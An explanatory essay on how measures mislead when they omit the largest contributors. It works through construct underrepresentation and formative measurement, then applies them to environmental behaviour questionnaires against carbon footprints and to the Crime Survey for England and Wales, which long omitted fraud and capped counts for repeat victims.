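# When a measure leaves out the largest contributors: surveys, test batteries and AI benchmarks

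## How an omission distorts a measure

Suppose a city council wants to know how much energy each household uses in a year and sends out a questionnaire about lamps, covering how many each household owns, their type and how many hours a day they are on. It has no questions about heating. Household A has a few LED lamps that use 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year and a draughty house that takes 14,000 kWh to heat. Household B has old halogen lamps that use 500 kWh and a well-insulated flat that takes 4,000 kWh to heat. A uses about three times as much energy as B for lighting and heating combined, but the questionnaire results put B's use at five times A's.

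Both households answered carefully and would give much the same answers next month, and the lamp questions agree well with one another. The questionnaire would therefore pass the usual checks of reliability, which test whether repeated measurements or different questions give consistent results. It is misleading because it leaves out whatever uses most of the energy. Surveys of behaviour and psychological test batteries can have the same fault, as can benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems.

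An *indicator* is one question, test item or task whose result enters a measure. A *contributor* is a component or cause that accounts for part of the quantity of interest, whether or not any indicator records it. Lamps and heating are both contributors here, but only lamps have indicators. The *coverage share* is the part of the total quantity that comes from contributors the measure includes. It is 100 out of 14,100 kWh, or 0.7%, for household A and 500 out of 4,500 kWh, or 11%, for household B. Adding one good question about heating would raise both shares to 100%, while adding ten more about lamps would not change either.

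### Construct underrepresentation

Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), calls this fault in tests construct underrepresentation, which occurs when a test leaves out important parts of its construct, the attribute its scores are meant to represent. He treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a score, so the same questions can be adequate for one claim and too narrow for another. The lamp questionnaire, for example, would be a good survey of household lighting. Baghaei (2008), in *The Rasch Model as a Construct Validation Tool*, cites Messick's rule that a test's content should be as broad as the construct people invoke when they interpret its scores. The council can therefore repair its survey by widening the questions or narrowing the claim.

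According to Messick, each question must be relevant, and the questions together must cover all the important parts of the domain. Questions about lamps are relevant to energy use, but they leave out other important parts of it. Full coverage is hard to achieve in practice, particularly in assessments built from long, realistic tasks. Each task takes so much time that examiners usually have to choose between looking deeply at a few and covering many.

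Unlike the error from an omission, random error roughly cancels over many answers. A respondent may guess the hours of lamp use too high one month and too low the next. Messick treats error from the particular tasks, occasions and scorers in an assessment as a matter of reliability. But the choice of tasks can lead to either kind of error. If the council drew its questions at random from a list of all household uses of energy, one draw might miss heating by chance and further draws would correct that, but they could not correct for a list that left heating out.

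A score can also reflect something it is not meant to measure. Messick calls this construct-irrelevant variance, and one of his examples is a test of subject knowledge written in difficult prose, which lowers the scores of weak readers who know the subject. A reading passage that some pupils already know raises their scores. In the council's survey, a wish to look thrifty might lower some people's answers. Such influences are steady, so repeating the questionnaire does not remove them, just as it does not fill an omission. To correct for them, the council has to take something out of the score, whereas correcting an omission means adding something. Messick thinks that every assessment both leaves out something relevant and includes something irrelevant.

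Finally, an unrepresentative sample is a fault in who answered. If homeowners return the form far more often than tenants, the council can chase up the missing tenants or give more weight to the tenants who did reply. But even if the council heard from every household in the city, its figure would be very exact and still cover only lamps.

### Sums and traits

The harm an omission does depends on how the indicators relate to the quantity being measured. Household energy use is a *summed quantity*, the total of its contributors, and the measurement literature calls the indicators of such a quantity formative. An *underlying trait* is a disposition or ability that researchers take to cause the answers or scores, and its indicators are called reflective indicators or effect indicators. *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement* (Edwards, 2011) gives job autonomy as an example. Employees rate three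 statements about doing their work their own way and making their own decisions, and the autonomy they perceive influences all three ratings.

Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, trace the wide interest in this distinction to a 1991 article by Bollen and Lennox, and take from it a simple check, which is to ask what happens when one indicator is dropped. If the indicators reflect a single trait, the remaining ones keep the same relations with it, and the researcher loses some precision. But a researcher might measure social interaction as time spent with friends, family, strangers and coworkers. Leaving out coworkers changes the quantity being measured, and the change may be large for someone who spends the whole day in an open-plan office.

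Bollen and Bauldry's other check tests the direction of influence. The researcher imagines a change in the construct and considers whether all the indicators would change, then imagines a change in one indicator and considers whether the construct would change. Bollen and Bauldry apply this check to five health questions that 483 people answered in the 1991 American General Social Survey. If people come to feel healthier overall, they will probably rate their health higher and be more satisfied with it, so those two questions reflect perceived health. The other three questions were about illness that led to a doctor's visit and about spells of hospital treatment or disability. A hospital stay may well change how healthy someone feels, but feeling less healthy does not by itself put anyone in hospital. One questionnaire can therefore contain both indicators that reflect a construct and indicators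 that influence it, and the construct's name does not show which are which.

Adding a component can also change what a score means. *Indexing vs. Measuring*, a short note on rehabilitation medicine, discusses the Functional Independence Measure, which scores abilities such as bladder control, walking and bathing. A therapist could also teach a patient to drive a motorised wheelchair, but adding that skill to the score would change what "functional independence" means. The note treats the score as an index defined by its components, with no single trait behind them.

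A measure can lose an indicator and still capture the underlying trait only if the remaining indicators reflect that trait over the range that matters. Baghaei describes an imaginary 14-item test in which a group of people are able enough for the twelve easiest items but not for the other two. They all appear equally able even if they aren't, because the test has no items between the twelfth and thirteenth in difficulty to separate them. Baghaei counts this gap as construct underrepresentation too, although it reduces precision at one level of ability rather than leaving out part of the ability itself.

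Treating a sum as if it were a trait can create the very omission at issue. Researchers often judge a scale by Cronbach's alpha, an index of how consistently its items vary together:

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where k is the number of items. Take five lamp questions, each scaled to a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.6 between every pair. The variance of the total is 17 and alpha is 0.88. Now add a heating question that has no correlation with the lamp questions. The variance of the total becomes 18 and alpha drops to 0.80. A common routine for tidying up a scale is to delete any item whose removal raises alpha, and that routine would delete heating. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, warns against deletions of this sort and points out that internal consistency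 is no criterion of validity for formative indicators. The reverse inference fails as well. As Edwards observes, a low alpha does not show that a set of items is formative, because they may just be poor items.

### The dispute over formative measurement

Edwards goes further, arguing that researchers should give up formative measurement altogether, a harder line than he took in his earlier work. One of his objections is that merging separate ratings of an employee's task performance, dedication and helpfulness into one variable creates the same ambiguity as asking for a single rating of all three. Questionnaire writers avoid such questions because nobody could tell what the rating referred to.

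He also objects that researchers cannot estimate the weights of a formative model from the formative indicators alone. They have to add at least two reflective measures that the construct influences, directly or through some outcome, and the weights depend on which ones they choose. An indicator may look important with one set of these measures and trivial with another. The models also treat the formative answers as free of error, although people misremember their parents' income or prefer not to reveal it.

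Edwards's objection most relevant to omissions is about causes. Formative models usually have arrows running from the measures to the construct. If the construct consists of its measures, those arrows cannot stand for causation, since a cause has to be distinct from its effect and a part is not distinct from its whole. If the construct is separate from its measures, the arrows should start from what is being measured instead. For example, income may affect a person's standing in society, but the number written on a form is only a fallible record of income. Edwards would give each facet its own reflective indicators or, where the construct is only a name for its facets, drop it and study the facets side by side.

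Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, answer seven criticisms of this kind, including the ones about error and mixed dimensions. They reply that some rest on tautologies and others describe problems that all indicators share. They also accuse the critics of confusing two types of indicator, which Bollen and Bauldry had already separated. Job loss and divorce are *causal* indicators of exposure to stress because they affect it, and the model includes a term for its other causes. A *composite* is an exact weighted sum of its indicators, with no such term, and its weights may change with the outcome the researcher wants to predict. On Bollen and Bauldry's view, the weights of true causal indicators should stay the same when the outcome changes. If they change by more than sampling error and rescaling can explain, the researcher has specified the model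 wrongly or does not have causal indicators of a single construct.

Specialists still disagree about whether to accept formative measurement. According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors now reject it, and Bollen and Diamantopoulos are among the few exceptions. This may overstate the agreement. The paper counts Hardin (2017) among the opponents, but in *A call for theory to support the use of causal-formative indicators*, Hardin calls the defence of formative measurement well reasoned and accepts several of its claims, including that constructs exist independently of their measures.

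Much of this dispute doesn't apply to something like energy use, which has a unit and can be metered without a questionnaire. It applies mainly to constructs such as job satisfaction and socioeconomic status, where people disagree about whether there is one thing to measure at all. Heating is part of total energy use, and nobody needs to call it a cause. Edwards's distinction between income and the answer about income is still useful, because it separates a contributor from an indicator. If the council deletes the heating question, the recorded sum loses a part, but the boilers burn as much gas as before. For a physical total, it is therefore safer to say that removing an indicator removes part of the recorded sum than to say it removes part of the construct, as writers on formative measurement often do.

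### Level, ranking and trend

That gap between the recorded sum and the actual one can be written down. Let T be the total, C the part that comes from covered contributors and O the part that comes from omitted ones:

T = C + O

Assume also that the measure gets C exactly right, so that any remaining error is due to the omission.

The most obvious error is in the *level*. The council records C, which is lower than T by O. If every household had the same coverage share and the council knew it, the council could divide each figure by that share to recover the total. But the share is 0.7% for household A and 11% for household B, so no single correction works for both.

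An error in *ranking* means that the measure puts people, places or systems in the wrong order. A good way to gauge the danger is the correlation between C and T. The covariance of C with C + O is the variance of C plus the covariance of C with O, and dividing by the two standard deviations (SD) gives

corr(C, T) = (Var C + Cov(C, O)) / (SD C × SD T)

Suppose the omitted part, O, has three times the standard deviation of the covered part, C (3 versus 1). The result then depends on how the two parts vary together. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that the measure puts two randomly chosen households in the right order, assuming C and O are jointly normal. A coin toss would give 50%.

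| Correlation of C with O | SD of T | Correlation of C with T | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 3.85 | 0.88 | about 84% |
| −0.5 | 2.65 | −0.19 | 44% |

In the middle row, the counted and omitted energy use are positively correlated. If richer households have both more lamps and bigger houses to heat, the lamp questions serve as a rough stand-in for heating, and the ranking is fairly accurate although the survey has missed most of the energy. But the council would be relying on a correlation it has not measured. In the bottom row the correlation is negative, perhaps because old, wasteful lamps are most common in small flats, and the measure does slightly worse than a coin flip. In general, the order tends to reverse once the correlation between C and O falls below −SD C / SD O, which is −1/3 with these numbers. Correlated omissions also matter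 to researchers who want to know how strongly each contributor affects an outcome, because the estimated effects of the included contributors can partly reflect the effects of the missing ones.

The *trend* can go wrong separately. Say that the covered part falls from 40 to 30 over ten years while the omitted part rises from 60 to 80. The measure falls by 25%. The total goes from 100 to 110, a rise of 10%. The growth of a total is the average of the growth of its parts, weighted by their shares at the start:

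growth of T = 0.40 × (−25%) + 0.60 × (+33.3%) = +10%

Meanwhile, the coverage share has fallen from 40% to 27%, so anyone who scales up the later figure using the earlier share will estimate a total of 75 when it is 110. Something like this could easily happen to the council if lighting use drops after a campaign for LED lamps while people build extensions and heat them.

A measure can have one of these errors without the others. If the omitted part is the same for every household, the level is wrong but the order is right. If the omitted part then grows by the same amount for every household, the order is still right each year but the trend is wrong. A high correlation with the total in a single year is therefore not evidence that the measure can track change.

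### The largest contributor and the largest differences

The correlation depends on how much C and O each vary and how they vary together, not on their means. The largest contributor to a total may therefore contribute nothing to the differences between people.

In a hypothetical block of flats, a central boiler supplies each flat with exactly 6,000 kWh of heat a year. Appliances use another 2,000 kWh on average, with a standard deviation of 600 kWh. One household in ten also charges an electric car at home, which takes 5,000 kWh a year. Across all flats, car charging adds only 500 kWh to the average but has a standard deviation of 1,500 kWh. Average appliance use is the same for households with and without an electric car. The average flat uses 8,500 kWh in total, divided as follows.

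| Contributor | Share of the average total | Share of the variance between flats |
|---|---|---|
| Heating | 71% | 0% |
| Appliances | 24% | 14% |
| Car charging | 6% | 86% |

A survey of heating and appliances covers 94% of the energy, but its correlation with the total across the flats is only 0.37. A survey of appliances and cars covers 29% and ranks every flat correctly. Edwards shows the same effect in the variance of a weighted sum, where the composite increasingly reflects one component as that component comes to vary more than the others. He sees this as a reason to distrust composites. It is also a reason to decide what a measure is for before choosing its items, because choosing them by their share of the total keeps the measured level close to the true one but may do little for the ranking.

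Messick's advice on coverage leaves a similar choice. He recommends choosing tasks by their functional importance, which he says may mean either what people actually do in a domain or what sets experts apart in it. He notes that the two readings would usually lead to different tasks. For example, a routine that takes up most of a working day belongs in a description of the job, but if everyone performs it equally well, it can't be used to tell practitioners apart.

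Whether a contributor varies also depends on whom the measure compares and when. Within the block, leaving out heating doesn't affect the council's ranking. If the council extends the survey to draughty houses elsewhere in the city, heating will probably account for most of the differences. If a cold winter adds 600 kWh to every flat in the block, energy use there rises by 7%, but the survey of appliances and cars shows no change.

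## Environmental behaviour questionnaires and carbon footprints

Environmental psychologists use the term *pro-environmental behaviour* for acts that benefit the environment or harm it as little as possible. They usually measure it with a questionnaire that lists acts such as sorting rubbish, turning off lights, buying organic vegetables or cycling to work. Respondents mark how often they do each one, from "never" to "always", and the researcher adds up or averages the answers. A *carbon footprint* is the amount of greenhouse gas that a person's consumption causes in a year, usually given in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (kg CO2e). Like household energy use, it is a total of separate amounts. A questionnaire score can represent an underlying trait, the person's general readiness to act for the environment, but readers can easily mistake it for a rough measure of the footprint.

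### What the questionnaires ask

Kleinhansl, List and Schwichow (2026), in *Mapping the Landscape of Pro-Environmental Behavior*, collected 6,372 indicators from 874 articles. They found the articles through 23 meta-analyses and systematic reviews, and excluded duplicates, articles they could not obtain or read, and articles that printed only sample questions. All three independently classified a random sample of 300 indicators. Their agreement was adequate (Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), and Kleinhansl then classified the rest alone.

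The review separates two groups of indicators. Those for *person properties* concern what someone generally does or would do, such as how often they eat meat in a typical week. Those for *behavioural properties* record one feature of a particular behaviour, such as the length of a shower or the product a participant picks in an experiment. These are the counts for the domains that matter most here:

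| Domain | Typical content | Person properties | Behavioural properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste | recycling, litter, amount of rubbish | 1,208 | 94 |
| Energy except heating | lights, screens, electricity use | 663 | 48 |
| Everyday mobility | walking, cycling, public transport, car use | 531 | 16 |
| General consumption | repairing things, buying greener products | 522 | 33 |
| Nutrition | organic produce, meat and dairy | 344 | 26 |
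| Water | turning off the tap while soaping hands | 310 | 37 |
| Heating and air conditioning | room temperature, insulation, type of heating | 184 | 7 |
| Mobility and tourism | long-distance trips and how people make them | 78 | 1 |

Most of the remaining indicators concern petitions, donations, information, nature or preparation for floods and heat. (The full columns add up to 6,260, so 112 indicators are missing from the published breakdown, too few to change the pattern.)

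Waste has almost seven times as many indicators as heating and air conditioning, and more than sixteen times as many as tourism, but it offers smaller potential savings than either. Kleinhansl and colleagues compare their counts with research on actual impact, including a 2020 review by Ivanova and colleagues of how far changes in consumption can cut emissions. They conclude that researchers ask more often about waste, water and electricity than about heating, long-distance travel and a vegan diet, which have high potential to cut emissions in rich countries.

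The number of questions about a domain sets an upper limit on how many articles asked about it, though the actual number may be lower. Even if no article had more than one indicator on heating or cooling, at most 191 of the 874 articles (22%) asked about it. For tourism, the limit is 79 articles (9%). Indicators that fall into several domains could raise these figures a little. Some articles studied a single behaviour, such as reusing hotel towels, and had no reason to ask about boilers or flights. The omissions matter for articles that drew conclusions about people's environmental behaviour as a whole.

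A questionnaire with many waste questions could be reasonable for a researcher interested in harms other than climate change, since litter damages rivers and beaches regardless of its effect on the climate. The counts also cover articles only up to 2021, so they describe the literature before researchers had time to respond to that year's criticism of it, which is discussed below.

Better coverage would not by itself make these questionnaires measure a carbon footprint. About 96% of the indicators for person properties are self-reports, and only 180, about 3%, use a physical unit such as litres, kilometres or kilowatt-hours. Nobody can convert "I often take the car" into kilograms of CO2 without knowing how far the person drives and in what car. About half the indicators were new, or at least came without a reference to an earlier source, so the gap in coverage does not come from everybody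 copying one old questionnaire. Researchers had many chances to ask about heating and mostly asked about other things.

### A German survey that measured both

*Good Intents, but Low Impacts* (Moser and Kleinhückelkotten, 2018) compared what people said about their efforts with an estimate of their footprints. Interviewers questioned 1,012 adults across Germany face to face in March and April 2014, for 45 minutes on average.

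The researchers calculated each footprint by asking about the home, appliances, journeys and food, and multiplying the answers by published figures for energy use and emissions. For laundry, they multiplied the number of loads by the energy consumption of a machine in that efficiency class and divided the result by the number of people in the household. The average footprint was 4,547 kg CO2e a year, and average energy use was 13,677 kWh.

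The researchers measured *self-reported behaviour* by asking people how much they agreed that they organise their daily life to use as few natural resources as possible, and that they try to do so even at substantial extra cost and effort. They used two more statements to measure *environmental self-identity*, which is how much people see themselves as the sort of person who saves resources. They then predicted self-reported behaviour, energy use and footprint from self-identity and seven social and economic characteristics, including income, age and household size.

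A standardised regression coefficient, β, is the number of standard deviations by which an outcome changes when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Self-identity predicted self-reported behaviour with a β of 0.70, and no other predictor reached significance. Income was the best predictor of energy use (β = 0.25) and carbon footprint (β = 0.27), followed by home ownership (0.22 and 0.19). The coefficients for self-identity were −0.09 for energy use and −0.08 for footprint.

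Respondents rated the identity statements from 1 ("I totally agree") to 5 ("I totally disagree"), so a low number means a strong green identity. The behaviour statements used the same scale, so the 0.70 means that people with a stronger identity reported more effort. More kilowatt-hours or kilograms mean a larger footprint, so the −0.08 means that people with a stronger green identity had slightly *larger* footprints. The regression implies a difference of roughly 5% for each point on the five-point scale, compared with about 20% between owners and tenants.

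Moser and Kleinhückelkotten call the identity effect negligible. It also conflicts with several earlier studies. Some of those found that psychological variables had no effect on energy use after controlling for factors such as income, while others found a small effect in the hoped-for direction. It is therefore safer to conclude that a green identity did not go with a smaller footprint in this sample than that it made footprints bigger. Self-reported effort was no better a guide, since respondents who reported more effort tended to have slightly larger footprints (a correlation of 0.12). By the same conversion as for the lamp survey, anyone who used reported effort to guess which of two random respondents had the smaller footprint would be right about 46% of the time.

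The results for single behaviours help explain why. In the next table, a positive β means that people with a stronger green identity had or did more of the thing in the first column, regardless of how the item was originally coded.

| Behaviour | β of self-identity | Correlation with footprint |
|---|---|---|
| Kilometres by car | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| Living space per person | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Distance of longest holiday trip | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.37 |
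| Energy used by appliances | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| Number of energy-efficient appliances | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Eating little meat | 0.09 | −0.23 |
| Importance of buying organic food | 0.39 | 0.03 |

Organic food had by far the strongest link with green identity and almost none with the footprint. Car travel had the strongest link with the footprint, and people with a greener identity drove slightly more. Some of the footprint's correlation with car travel, living space and appliances arises because its calculation includes transport and housing. People with a greener identity ate less meat, the only high-impact behaviour on which they did better, although gender predicted meat consumption more strongly than identity did.

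People who owned a greater number of efficient appliances per head had larger carbon footprints, most likely because they also had higher incomes and bigger homes. Respondents would probably still score a point for owning one, because it looks like a green act. An efficient dishwasher does use less electricity than an old one, but as an indicator of a person's total footprint, owning one partly reflects how much that person can afford to buy.

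Moser and Kleinhückelkotten describe appliances as one of the four biggest contributors to energy use, along with living space, cars and holidays. But in their averages, appliances used only 526 kWh per person, about 4% of the total. This discrepancy does not affect the comparison between identity and footprint.

They also tested whether a green identity weakens the effect of income, so that rich people who care about the environment consume less than other rich people. The lines on their graphs sloped in that direction, but none of the interactions for high-impact behaviours was statistically significant. People with more money were slightly more likely to think of themselves as careful with resources, and they also had more to spend on travel and living space, which may partly explain the unexpected sign.

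### How far the German result reaches

The β of 0.70 says less than it seems to. The identity and behaviour statements are close paraphrases of each other, and the correlation between the two scores was 0.71. Random error in short scales pulls such a correlation down. The standard correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, here 0.76 and 0.74:

0.71 / √(0.76 × 0.74) = 0.95

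A corrected correlation this close to 1 suggests that the two pairs of statements measured nearly the same thing. Moser and Kleinhückelkotten acknowledge that the items were probably not distinct enough. They chose general statements because the interview was too short for a list of acts and because they wanted to avoid repeating the questions used to calculate the footprint. The study therefore directly tests whether people who claim to save resources do so, but it offers only indirect evidence about the long lists of recycling, lighting and shopping questions that most researchers use.

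The footprint estimate is also incomplete. It covers only housing, transport and food, and for the first two it counts only direct energy use. It therefore omits emissions from building houses and manufacturing cars, as well as those from clothes and furniture. If richer people buy more of these things, income would probably predict a fuller footprint even better. The estimate also depends on what respondents remembered. The researchers had hoped to use energy bills, but fewer than half the households could produce one. They adapted their own footprint calculator because, they report, existing ones are often inconsistent and opaque. Income was the best of the eight predictors in the model, but all eight together explained only a fifth of the variation in footprints.

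*Limited overlap among behavioral tasks, pro-environmental propensity, and carbon footprint* (Bosshard, Berger and colleagues, 2024) supplies some of what the German survey lacked. In this preregistered study, 575 residents of England completed three measures online: one of carbon footprint, one of environmentalist identity, and an actual list of acts, the Recurring Pro-environmental Behavior Scale. They also did two tasks with real consequences. In the Carbon Emission Task, participants choose repeatedly between a cash bonus that comes with real carbon emissions and no bonus with no emissions (*Carbon Emission Task Documentation*). In the Work for Environmental Protection Task, they can volunteer effort to earn donations for an environmental organisation.

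The two tasks correlated weakly with each other and weakly to moderately with identity and the list of acts. People who scored higher on the list, or who gave up more money in the carbon task, had slightly smaller footprints. Identity and the effort task had no such relation to footprint size. Higher income and wealth correlated moderately with larger footprints.

Two quite different samples therefore gave similar results for identity and money. Their results differ for self-reported behaviour, most likely because the questions took different forms. A list of specific acts includes at least some that affect emissions, while a general statement lets respondents decide for themselves what counts as saving resources. Even so, the list was only weakly related to the footprint. Its name indicates that it covers recurring behaviour, which leaves out buying a house or a heating system.

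### Intent and impact

Environmental psychologists have argued for decades about what follows from such findings. In 2000, Paul Stern distinguished behaviour intended to help the environment from behaviour that has a large impact on it, whatever people intend. In *The case for impact-focused environmental psychology* (2021), Nielsen, Cologna and colleagues, including Stern, argue that researchers should put impact first. They blame the neglect of high-impact behaviour on the theory behind the questionnaires. A scale that assumes one attitude underlies all its items has little room for acts that depend mostly on money, laws or local infrastructure. Questionnaires therefore rarely ask about buying a home or a car, installing solar panels or deciding how many children to have, and when they do, the question is usually hypothetical.

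They also argue that researchers cannot fill the gap by extrapolating, because the psychological factors that predict low-impact behaviour predict high-impact behaviour much less well. They propose starting from an environmental problem and using methods such as life-cycle assessment to find the behaviour that contributes most to it. Researchers would then ask how much that behaviour can change, who does it and in what circumstances, and test ways of changing it. They would build theory only after repeating this for other behaviours.

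Behaviours can't be ranked by the size of their savings alone, because some can be changed more than others. Suppose a renovation saves 1,000 kg a year but a campaign persuades only 2% of households to do it, while a smaller change saves 20 kg and every household adopts it. Both save an average of 20 kg a year per household.

van Valkengoed, Steg and colleagues (2021), in *Theory enhances impact*, agree that more research could deal with high-impact behaviour, but they deny that theory stands in the way. They list theory-based studies of energy use, meat, car use and purchases. They also object that Nielsen and colleagues treat high impact as if it meant high cost. Voting for a green party or supporting a climate policy may have a large effect and costs the individual little, and psychological variables predict both. Established theories include context as well as attitudes, they add, and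 a researcher needs some theory to decide which possible causes of a behaviour to examine in the first place.

The counts by Kleinhansl and colleagues support each side on different behaviours. They include 547 indicators on everyday mobility and 370 on nutrition, so researchers have not ignored cars and food, but those are things people do every week. The reply is weaker on the rare decisions that Nielsen and colleagues had in mind. It lists studies of solar panels and green housing, but judging by their titles, these dealt with interest and purchase intention, which is close to the original complaint about hypothetical questions. The reply also cites evidence from health psychology that interventions with a strong basis in theory change behaviour more. That is a good reason to use theory once someone has chosen a behaviour, but it doesn't show whether researchers have been choosing the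 right ones.

Another defence of the questionnaires doesn't claim that they measure impact. Kaiser, Byrka and Hartig argued in 2010 that acts as different as recycling and cycling can all be signs of one environmental attitude, which shows in how much effort and inconvenience a person will accept. On this view, whether an act belongs in the scale doesn't depend on how much carbon it saves. An act that saves very little can be a good item if committed people do it and others don't bother.

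This defence works, but it limits what a score can show. Suppose a pensioner without a car lives in a small flat, never flies and has no interest in the environment, while a well-paid engineer recycles everything, buys organic food and flies to three conferences a year. The pensioner has the lower questionnaire score and the smaller footprint, and both results are correct. With a valid propensity scale, a researcher can say that the engineer is more willing to act for the environment, study what makes people willing, or test whether a campaign has made them more so. The scale does not show that the engineer emits less or that a campaign which raised scores has cut emissions. The footprint can show how much each person emits and where the largest savings are, but a small footprint is not evidence of good intentions, because poor people may also have small footprints.

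The propensity reading isn't automatically right either. Kleinhansl and colleagues review research finding that different general scales agree with one another only to a limited extent, and the weak correlation between the two tasks in England raises the same doubt. Almost a quarter of the person indicators in their collection were about willingness or intention, though researchers often call the result "behaviour" in their titles. Answers to such questions may be good evidence of a propensity, but they don't measure anything that has already happened to the environment.

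### Why rare, costly acts make awkward questions

The largest contributors also drop out for practical reasons. Kleinhansl and colleagues mention floor effects, which arise when nearly everyone gives the lowest possible answer. Suppose that 2% of respondents insulated their home last year and 50% always recycle. Even if everyone who insulated also recycles, the correlation between the two answers cannot exceed about 0.14, because almost all the recyclers answered "no" to insulation. Deleting items to raise alpha would probably remove the insulation question, as it would the heating question in the council's survey.

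The time period a question covers is also a problem. If people replace their boiler every twenty years, only about one owner in twenty will report doing so in the past twelve months. More will say yes if asked whether they have *ever* replaced one, but that answer is the same for someone who installed a heat pump last year and someone who installed a gas boiler in 1998.

Many people could not install a new heating system even if they wanted to, because they lack the money or because they rent, as 72% of the German respondents did. A tenant's "no" to a question about insulation is almost useless for a propensity scale, because it reflects the landlord's decision. A footprint still has to include the heat lost through the uninsulated walls, whoever is responsible for them. Moser and Kleinhückelkotten had a related problem with their question about the longest holiday trip. They coded people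 who had taken no holiday as missing, which left 512 of 1,012 respondents. That is defensible in a study of how far holidaymakers travel, but a footprint has to include the people who stayed at home and count their holiday emissions as zero.

Nielsen and colleagues suggest adding high-impact behaviour to large panel surveys, which question the same people repeatedly and include enough of them to capture uncommon events. Kleinhansl and colleagues suggest asking about support for environmental policies instead, because far more people can express support than can replace a boiler. Such an item would distinguish well between people on a propensity scale. It would help little in estimating a footprint, because nobody can say how many kilograms of emissions one person's support for a carbon tax prevents. Researchers have already used such items often. The review found 912 civic and political indicators,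 almost five times as many as for heating and cooling.

A footprint survey can avoid the problem more simply by asking about the lasting result of a rare decision rather than the decision itself. Few people move house or buy a car in a given year, but nearly everyone can say how large their home is and what fuel their car takes. In the German survey, only ten people did not know the size of their home. Living space varied widely between respondents and had one of the higher correlations with the footprint. It was almost unrelated to environmental self-identity, so a researcher building a propensity scale would have good reason to leave it out.

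## A crime survey that omitted fraud and capped repeat victims

Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales ask people which crimes they have experienced, whether or not they told the police. The survey's figures go back to 1981, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has been responsible for it since 2012. For decades, its annual crime total left out fraud and many of the attacks on repeat victims.

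### From interviews to national estimates

Each year interviewers speak in person to about 31,000 people aged 16 or over, one from each selected household, and ask about the previous twelve months. According to ONS's *Crime in England and Wales QMI* (2026), a report on the quality of the figures, 48% of those selected took part in the latest full year. The response rate used to be much higher, but ONS found that the fall has had little effect on the reliability of the estimates.

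The interviewer fills in up to six victim forms for each respondent. Each form describes either a single incident or a *series*, in which the same thing was done repeatedly under the same circumstances and probably by the same people. For a series, the respondent can give a number of incidents from 2 to 96 or answer "more than 96/too many to count", which is coded as 97 in the data.

Statisticians then weight the answers. The survey interviews one adult in each selected household, so someone who shares a home with three other adults has a one in four chance of being chosen, and their answers get more weight than those of someone who lives alone. Other weights correct for oversampling in less populous police areas and for groups that respond less often, and scale the sample up to the household population. In 2013/14 a sample of 35,371 represented about 45.3 million adults, so the average respondent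 stood for about 1,280 people. One assault reported by such a respondent would add about 1,280 assaults to the national estimate, and sixty would add about 77,000 if the statisticians counted them all.

### The missing fraud

In October 2015, ONS added questions about fraud and computer misuse, which includes hacking and viruses. For the first two years, interviewers asked only half the sample these questions, so that ONS could check whether they harmed the rest of the survey and protect its older figures.

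The first results, for the year ending March 2016, showed 3.8 million frauds and 2.0 million computer offences, compared with 6.3 million incidents of all other kinds counted by ONS. About 6.5% of adults had been victims of fraud, a higher proportion than for any other type of crime. BBC News' *Nearly six million fraud and cyber crimes last year, ONS says* noted that ONS at first kept these estimates separate from its headline figure. ONS combined them once it had a full year of interviews. For the year ending September 2016, the old list of offences gave 6.2 million incidents, and the longer list gave a new headline figure of 11.8 million. The old headline figure therefore covered only 53% of the crime that the survey now counts.

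Fraud has since become a larger part of the total. In the year ending June 2026, it accounted for 4.5 million of 9.7 million incidents, or 46%. The table compares these ONS figures with those for the year ending March 2017, the earliest comparable year.

| Millions of incidents | Year ending March 2017 | Year ending June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3.4 | 4.5 | +34% |
| Computer misuse | 1.8 | 0.8 | −54% |
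| All other headline crime | 6.0 | 4.4 | −27% |
| Total | 11.2 | 9.7 | −14% |

If ONS had never added the new questions, it would now report a fall almost twice as steep as it does. Leaving them out would have distorted the trend as well as the level, even though one of the two missing contributors was shrinking.

The best-known claim from the survey is that crime has fallen a long way since 1995. In 2014, ONS described crime as 60% below its 1995 peak and at its lowest since the survey began. For 1995, the survey estimated 11.6 million thefts, 4.5 million violent incidents and 3.4 million cases of criminal damage, a total of 19.5 million. The same three categories now come to about 4.3 million, a fall of 78%. Adding fraud and computer misuse brings the current total to 9.7 million. Nobody knows how much fraud there was in 1995, but even if there was no fraud or computer misuse that year,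 total crime has fallen by half, and any fraud in 1995 would make the fall larger.

So the claim still holds, although the 78% fall applies to crime as a whole only if fraud and computer misuse fell just as steeply. In 2016, ONS similarly compared the 5.8 million newly counted offences with a fall of 10.2 million property crimes since the peak. The separate trends for theft, violence and criminal damage don't depend on the fraud questions. But this reasoning doesn't work for two years whose old totals differed by only two or three million, because unrecorded fraud could easily have reversed their order.

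### Counting no more than five

The survey did include questions about violence from the start, but statisticians left out some of the incidents that respondents reported. Until 2019 they counted at most five incidents from any one series. The limit applied to each victim form, so a respondent with several forms could contribute more than five. Similarly, Canada counted at most three incidents per series, and the United States long excluded series of six or more altogether.

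To see the effect of such a limit, suppose a small survey finds 40 people who each suffered one assault, 25 men and 15 women, and two women whose partners assaulted them 50 times each. The following year, only 30 people suffer a single assault, but the two women suffer 60 each.

| | Incidents reported | Incidents counted with a limit of five |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 140 | 50 |
| Women's share in the first year | 82% | 50% |
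| Second year | 150 | 40 |
| Change | +7% | −20% |

The limit leaves out most of the violence and makes women's share of it look much smaller. It also makes a small rise look like a clear fall, because the two women already count for the maximum and further violence against them can't raise the figure.

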